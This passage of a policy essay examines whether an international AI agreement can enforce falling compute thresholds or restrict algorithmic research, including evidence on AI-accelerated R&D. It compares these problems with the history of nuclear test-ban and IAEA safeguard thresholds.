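Here p is the chance of detection, C the loss from being caught and G the gain from cheating. A verification system does not have to catch every violation. If a government would lose ten times what it hopes to gain if caught, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter it.

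Algorithmic progress weakens this kind of deterrence too, because shorter runs leave less time for discovery. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret 16-chip cluster. Over a 730-day run, the chance of catching it is about 71%, so the penalty needs to be only 1.4 times the gain. If the compute needed falls tenfold, the run takes 73 days, the chance drops to about 12%, and the penalty must be more than eight times the gain. The 5% is invented, but any constant monthly chance gives the same pattern.

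False alarms also weaken deterrence. A commenter on *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, another LessWrong post, objected that the argument works only if an alarm means someone has cheated. Governments are unlikely to impose severe sanctions, let alone attack a data centre, over a signal that often comes from a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. Demanding stronger proof before acting would lower p, and responding more mildly would lower C.

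Barnett argues that states must believe both that others will detect violations and that consequences will follow, in extreme cases military ones. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. The same worry would reduce G, since a government that expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable gains nothing by building it first. A government that expects to control it might think building it first is worth almost any penalty, in which case a small chance of detection would not be enough to deter it.

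## Evidence on whether an agreement would slow algorithmic progress

A falling compute threshold stays enforceable for longer if algorithms improve more slowly, and an agreement might slow that improvement. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a cap on compute could slow algorithmic progress. An agreement could also restrict the research directly. Even a partial slowdown would help, because reducing the yearly fall in required compute from tenfold to threefold would roughly double the time before a hidden site could host a dangerous training run.

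### What past innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, published in July 2025, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and calculated the combined speed of the chips. The last column below converts his operation totals into running time on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

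| Innovation | Experiments (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into units | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm, a cheaper form of normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention, which makes better use of chip memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 11 hours |
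| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs about 51 H100s |

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, and so would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the count overstates the caps' effect, because researchers could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less compute.

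A cap on FLOP and a cap on cluster size block different work. Developing nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of them still need a short test on many chips, so a cap on cluster size might stop them even though a cap on FLOP would not.

The trend is more favourable to caps. Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending more, not just buying cheaper chips. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap of 16 H100s would then stretch a typical project to two years.

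But the growth may reflect how much compute researchers had, not how much they needed. Laboratories with more chips run larger experiments, and nobody has seen how they would work if chips were scarce. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and favour methods suited to small models. On the other hand, gaps in the data suggest that it understates the compute needed, since papers seldom report failed experiments and often leave large-scale tests to later work. The data also omit post-training and whatever closed companies have kept secret.

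### Innovations that pay off in large runs

Barnett counted every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 95%. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated how much compute each innovation saves. They called an improvement compute-dependent if its benefit depends on scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale.

They took most of their estimates from published papers and tested five innovations themselves by training GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each innovation, they measured the ratio of the compute used by the baseline to the compute needed to match its loss with the innovation. A ratio below 1 means that the innovation needed more compute than the baseline.

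| Innovation | Type | Gain from published results | Measured at 50 million | Measured at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
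| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The experiments support the distinction only weakly. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while fully training the larger model takes about 600,000. At the larger size, the compute-dependent methods stopped doing harm but still showed no benefit, and the compute-independent ones lost about half their combined gain. The results for the larger model also contain an error. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition means a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.96 and 0.93. The transformer and mixture of experts, which account for most of the estimated gains, were too costly or too complex to test.

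Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, guesses in his summary of it, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that compute-dependent innovations produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He therefore expects hardware controls to slow progress considerably but not stop it.

Both studies conclude that limits on hardware would not halt algorithmic progress, but they disagree about how much would remain. Under Barnett's caps, half of the innovations survive, whereas Josephson thinks the gains available without large runs are "small peanuts" next to the rest.

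The disagreement shrinks once the compute needed to invent a method is separated from the size of the run that benefits most from it. The transformer is the clearest compute-dependent case in the Chicago study, but its inventors tested it on eight chips, and by Barnett's total, 16 H100s could run all their experiments in less than an hour. Its benefit was already visible then, since the Chicago team estimates that a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched a translation system that had used over 20 times as much. Researchers under a cap could still have found the transformer, but they would not have learned how valuable it becomes in very large runs. Mixture of experts is a better example for supporters of caps, because its overhead can outweigh its benefits in small models, and a researcher limited to small runs might have dropped it.

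According to Josephson, Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at the leading laboratories. The MIRI draft would allow experiments of that size only at monitored sites, so if Josephson is right, the cap on clusters would hinder secret research more than Barnett's count suggests.

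Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, has since argued that scale-dependence matters less than it seems. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Their runs grow little in that time, so they would measure most of the same progress if run sizes stayed fixed. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle whether this guess is right.

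*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a much stronger link between compute and progress. It assumes that investment in compute feeds into algorithmic progress. It then derives that compute and the length of task AI agents can complete must grow in proportion, from the fact that both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Taken literally, the model implies that a treaty that stopped compute from growing would eventually stop algorithmic progress too. But two steady trends cannot show that one causes the other, and the model's assumptions rule out rapid software improvement on fixed hardware.

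### The MIRI draft's ban on research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts algorithmic research directly rather than relying on compute caps to slow it. They include the restriction because steady progress, sudden jumps and paradigms outside deep learning all threaten any compute threshold. One jump they consider is a method that makes far better use of fine-tuning.

The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Countries would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. A Research Controls division would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

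The draft's AI Technique Whitelist sets out the methods approved for declared runs. It covers model designs, optimisers, ways of splitting text, reinforcement-learning algorithms, and methods for selecting and generating data. Prompting is exempt because it does not change a model's parameters. Inspectors would check the training code before a run, and an unlisted method would be evidence of banned research.

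Such a list would be easier to enforce for code than for data. Inspectors can see a new optimiser in the program, but they may not be able to tell from a finished text collection how someone chose or wrote the text. This is a serious gap, since better data may explain much of recent progress. Inspectors could at least use their access to the training data to test whether models trained on a collection are unusually good.

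Most of the other checks focus on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. If credible evidence pointed to a secret project, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the order would need consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

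Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. From the 2,708 names credited on six major models, they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

Compliance would be hard to verify. The draft concedes that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort but might miss a few researchers using ordinary hardware. The low cost of past innovations supports this worry. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government unwilling to open its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open a classified research programme. However, he thinks the small number of top researchers would help with verification,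 because a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed.

The research ban would hinder science. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect the ban to be somewhat broad within AI, though narrow outside it. The boundary would be difficult to draw because a method that trains a medical model with a tenth of the compute might well do the same for a general one. Permission to work on applications therefore does not settle whether someone may publish a better way of building them. The draft's definition of AI may also be too broad, and Scher and colleagues want to refine it so that it does not cover spellcheckers.

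American law has precedents for restricting technical information. It treats much nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even privately, and the government controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996. Courts have not settled whether the nuclear rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. AI methods would be harder to contain than bomb designs were, because companies and universities have published them for years.

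### AI systems that do the research

Both the interviews and the estimates of how many people matter assume that people do the research, an assumption that weakened considerably in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes unusual access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

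*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are used, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and stresses that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration.

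A doubled pace would matter greatly for a threshold. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, yearly progress at fixed compute is proportional to the logarithm of the catch-up rate. Doubling that progress would raise a threefold yearly rate to ninefold, and a hidden site would become large enough in half the time. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, threefold would become about 4.7-fold. This conversion is only a rough guide, because METR measured the progress of one company's models, not the compute needed to copy an old capability.

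There are reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the change. Progress accelerated in April 2024, by 90% according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, long before AI systems did much research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that even if researchers produce much more code, research need not speed up by the same amount, because coding is only part of the work. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

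In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, interprets it as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

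Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different explanation. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. His argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

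Labour here includes work by AI systems. The formula also gives a rough answer to how much a cap would slow research. Suppose an agreement cut the compute available for experiments tenfold and left labour unchanged:

10^(−0.45) ≈ 0.35

Algorithmic progress would slow to 35% of its former speed. A tenfold yearly fall in required compute would become about 2.3-fold, and a threefold fall about 1.5-fold. For a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a dangerous model needing 10^27 FLOP, the time left would rise from 2.3 years to about 6.6, assuming required compute had been falling threefold a year. Most changes to a threshold could not add that much time, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

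By the same formula, however, 6.6 times as much labour would restore the original speed, and AI systems can supply labour far faster than universities can train people. The formula's exponents are also modelling assumptions that nobody has tested against a tenfold cut in compute, and the cut would apply fully only to researchers who obey the agreement.

The MIRI draft does little to limit AI labour. It allows people to keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. The METR findings make that assumption doubtful for models from late 2026. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Controls on running models would be much more intrusive than controls on training, because a few chips can run a trained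 model.

### Lowering the threshold or restricting the research

A treaty could let algorithms improve and keep lowering the threshold, or it could try to stop them from improving so that the threshold can stay fixed. Inspectors would have different tasks under each policy.

| | Lower the threshold | Restrict the research |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must find | Ever smaller clusters | Banned work that may need only a few people and chips |
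| Work at declared sites | Checking chips and FLOP against new limits | Checking code and data for unlisted methods |
| Main sources of evidence | Chip records, power use, satellite images | Interviews, employment records, informants |
| Who bears the cost | Owners of small clusters | AI researchers, and anyone who would benefit from better methods |
| Burden over time | Grows each year | Fairly steady, until AI systems can do the research |
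| Effect of a secret breakthrough | Threshold is too high until someone notices | The same, and the ban makes it harder to notice |

Inspectors can measure whether a cluster exceeds a compute threshold, but deciding whether a project counts as banned research takes judgement, and two rival governments would often disagree. However, a threshold that keeps falling eventually covers clusters that inspectors cannot find. A research ban could delay that point even if some people broke it, because any slowdown in algorithmic progress means the threshold takes longer to fall that far.

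Neither lowering the threshold nor banning algorithmic research works well alone for more than a few years. A treaty that only lowers its threshold has to do so faster than algorithms improve, and AI systems may now be speeding up that improvement. A treaty that only bans research has no protection if the ban fails unnoticed, because nobody would know that the threshold had become too high. A modest automatic cut to the threshold each year would therefore be useful insurance even if the ban seemed to be working.

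Restricting research compute is an intermediate option. Inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from ordinary use of existing models at every declared site, but they would not have to judge each idea. Companies already hold some of the necessary information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee them, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. Evaluators invited by a company are a much weaker safeguard than inspectors from a rival state, and the figures would not cover hidden sites.

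OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on pre-training loss, which would not weaken as pre-training became more efficient. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Apart from the shift to reinforcement learning that Kaplan warned of, the main drawback for a treaty is that inspectors could only measure the loss of models they knew about.

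AI systems that can do research make it harder to separate a research ban from a lower compute threshold. If a few chips running an existing model can do useful research, inspectors enforcing the ban would have to find those chips and learn what the model is working on. They would face the same small, scattered sites that make a very low threshold unenforceable, and the research would be even harder to recognise than a training run.

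## How nuclear agreements set thresholds against detection limits

Two nuclear agreements give some evidence of what happens when a threshold and the ability to check it change at different speeds. In the first, monitoring improved for two decades while the threshold did not change. In the second, the threshold also stayed the same, although critics argued that the danger began well below it.

### The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests

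In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for the MIRI draft. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, in space and under water.

The two governments chose the 150-kiloton limit for reasons other than what they could monitor. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that his delegation left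 the figure to the two leaders and expected something between 100 and 300. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least.

The cap did not take effect until April 1976. Before then, the United States tested prototype warheads two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. An AI agreement with a gap of a year or two between signature and enforcement would encourage a similar rush.

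The cap also became somewhat less restrictive over time because weapons designers got better at predicting a warhead's full yield from a smaller test, an improvement that resembles algorithmic progress. If a test at a third of the intended yield was enough, as some experts thought, a 150-kiloton cap allowed new warheads of up to 450 kilotons.

### What seismologists could verify in 1988

The fullest public account of the detection limit is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. A monitoring network has to detect a tremor, work out whether a nuclear explosion caused it and estimate the yield. Detection was the easiest of these tasks. Instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away.

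Identification was harder, because a country could hide a test. The most effective method was to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which could make its low-frequency signal 70 times smaller. A hidden 5-kiloton test would then look like an ordinary explosion of about 70 tons, which a mine or quarry might set off. A cavity reduces high-frequency signals by a factor of only 7 to 10, but for small explosions these signals can mostly be detected only by stations inside the country. The detection limit therefore depended on what monitoring the Soviet Union would permit on its territory.

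| Yield | Conclusion of the Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests with high confidence |
| 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Monitoring needed stations throughout the country and rules on cavities and industrial explosions; most experts thought about 5 kilotons achievable, though estimates ran from 1 to 10 |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | No convincing evidence that a network could tell hidden tests from small earthquakes and industrial explosions |
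| Zero | Always below the detection limit, but a ban might still be worth having |

The cap was therefore 15 times higher than the smallest yield that outside stations could reliably monitor.

False alarms explain much of the difficulty of verifying a test ban at low yields. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, presented estimates by the seismologist Charles Archambeau to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988). The estimates give the yearly number of industrial explosions and shallow earthquakes with signals at least as large as that of a test hidden in a cavity.

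| Cap (kilotons) | Similar events a year | Of these, in areas suited to hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 4 |
| 5 | 470 | 25 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 230 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 1,300 |

Cutting the cap tenfold increased the number of suspicious events in the most worrying areas more than 300-fold. The search for small computing sites has the same problem.

### The argument over Soviet compliance

Even at 150 kilotons, where detection was certain, the two countries argued for years about how to measure a test's size. The hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site transmits it well. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet tests look too big. When American analysts applied it to their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons.

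In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed to correct for the difference, but by only about half as much as the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. As a result, the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations throughout the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cited the alleged violations in demanding much stricter verification. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the geology for what they called incorrect claims of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment also found the Soviet tests consistent with the cap, and noted that the same methods put about as many American tests as Soviet ones above it.

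President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, an on-site method that used a cable buried beside the bomb. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140. According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban liked CORRTEX mainly because it could not detect secret tests, and working on it took time away from the monitoring that a lower cap would need. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted strict limits on nuclear arms, but a Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration described the same strategy.

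### Proposals to lower the cap in steps

In June 1984 Japan's foreign minister, Shintaro Abe, proposed a way around the deadlock. Under the plan, set out in Japan's *Step-by-Step Approach to a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1984), governments would ban all tests above the smallest yield they could jointly verify at the time. They would then lower the cap as they improved their monitoring.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a similar plan four years later. The two countries would start with a cap of 10 kilotons but build a network designed to monitor down to 1 or 2. A few years of operation would settle arguments about how well the network worked, and the countries would then use periodic reviews to lower the cap to whatever it could verify. The office warned that the plan considered only verification, and that governments might prefer a higher or lower cap for other reasons.

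One such reason was the physics of the weapons. In a modern warhead, a small fission explosion, the primary, ignites a much larger fusion stage. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) calculated that designers need a yield of about 1 kiloton to test the fusion fuel that boosts a primary, and about 10 kilotons to test a primary able to ignite a large fusion stage. They therefore considered a cap of 1 kiloton, with an exception for about one test a year of 5 to 15 kilotons to check that existing weapons still worked. A 5-kiloton cap alone would have been much weaker, as Cochran estimated that it would have prevented only half of the roughly 95 American tests of 1980 to 1984.

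The House of Representatives voted in 1986 and again in 1987 to stop funding nuclear tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped and accepted monitoring. The first measure was dropped before a summit meeting, and the Senate defeated a similar proposal.

### From 150 kilotons to zero

The two countries never adopted an intermediate cap. Von Hippel and colleagues observed that as monitoring improved, opponents of a test ban argued less about verification and more about other concerns, such as keeping weapons reliable and developing new ones. Better monitoring made a lower cap possible, but Van der Vink and Paine concluded that the main obstacle had always been a lack of political will.

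The Senate approved the 1974 treaty only in September 1990, after negotiators had added new verification rules. By then the Cold War was ending, and within two years Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing. Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994 and ended in August 1996 without the unanimity that the conference's rules required (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The treaty has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by the United States, China and several other countries.

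A complete ban on nuclear tests caps yield at zero, which is below any detection limit. The argument for accepting this was that a country would gain little from tests small enough to escape notice, while a complete ban would do more than a higher cap to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The ban also removed the need to measure yields, since any nuclear explosion is a violation.

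The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. Kalau (2026), in *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*, reports that the network has never missed a confirmed test. This is limited evidence of its reliability, because a test that the whole network missed might never be confirmed. Building the network has been slow. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, from 2026, announces full coverage by its underwater stations for the first time, about 30 years after the treaty opened for signature. Still, the bans and moratoriums have mostly held, although India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

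### How much plutonium makes a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material into weapons. Its threshold is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures assume a country making its first bomb and allow for material lost in manufacture.

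Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, argued that the IAEA's significant quantities were far too high. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons. They estimated that the same design with 3 kilograms would still yield 1 kiloton, and that an advanced design would need only 1 kilogram to do the same. American designers had tested cores of 1 to 2 kilograms as early as 1951, and much of what they knew had since become public. Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut the significant quantities eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235.

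They illustrated the consequences with a plant that turns plutonium into reactor fuel. Suppose that 15 kilograms a year get stuck in its machinery, and that the operators can measure this residue to within 10%. The uncertainty then grows by 1.5 kilograms a year:

8 kg ÷ 1.5 kg a year ≈ 5 years

1 kg ÷ 1.5 kg a year ≈ 8 months

Inspectors would become seriously concerned after about five years at the existing threshold, but at the proposed one they would have to stop the plant and clean it out within the first year. Some plants already struggled to meet the existing standard, so a lower threshold would have required better measurement or much more frequent shutdowns.

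The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, said the agency had known for some time that 8 kilograms was too high, but that its member states set the figure. He estimated that lowering it could double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections. In a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint, the head of the agency's safeguards department wrote that repeated reviews of the mass needed for a weapon, the available weapons technology and the cost had not turned up enough reason to change the figure. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below the threshold.

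Outside experts disagreed about the right number. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with less material than the official figure and said lowering it would be a mistake. An executive at a company that reprocessed nuclear fuel said that refitting plants to measure smaller amounts would be ruinously expensive.

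The significant quantity for plutonium is still 8 kilograms. The IAEA focused instead on finding undeclared nuclear activities, and in 1997 adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

### Why computation is a harder case

While governments argued over the test treaty, seismologists learned to detect and measure smaller explosions, so the delay helped inspectors and the cap remained mostly effective. Delay over a compute threshold helps violators instead, because more efficient algorithms let them train equally capable models with less compute.

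Plutonium is a closer match for AI compute, because the amount needed for a bomb also turned out to be smaller than the threshold assumed. But physics limits how far that amount can fall, and nobody has identified a comparable limit for computation. Cochran and Paine estimated that the most advanced designs need about half as much plutonium as the Nagasaki design for a 20-kiloton yield. If they were right about the smallest bombs, the IAEA's figure was eight times too high after nearly three decades. Most evidence from released AI models suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls 5- to 20-fold a year. At that rate, a compute threshold that was right at the start would be eight times too high after 8 to 16 months.

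Test-ban negotiators also knew roughly what each lower cap would prevent, because the physics of boosting and of primaries provided reference points at about 1 and 10 kilotons. Drafters of a compute threshold have no such reference points, so they cannot tell which reduction in the threshold matters most.

Weapons developers also risked detection several times, since Cochran estimated that a new weapon took 5 to 10 tests. If each secret test had, hypothetically, a 30% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one of ten would be 97%. A violator of a compute threshold might need only one successful run and could divide it among several sites, whereas a country cannot learn the same things from ten 1-kiloton tests as from one 10-kiloton test. However, a training run lasts weeks or months, which gives inspectors more time.
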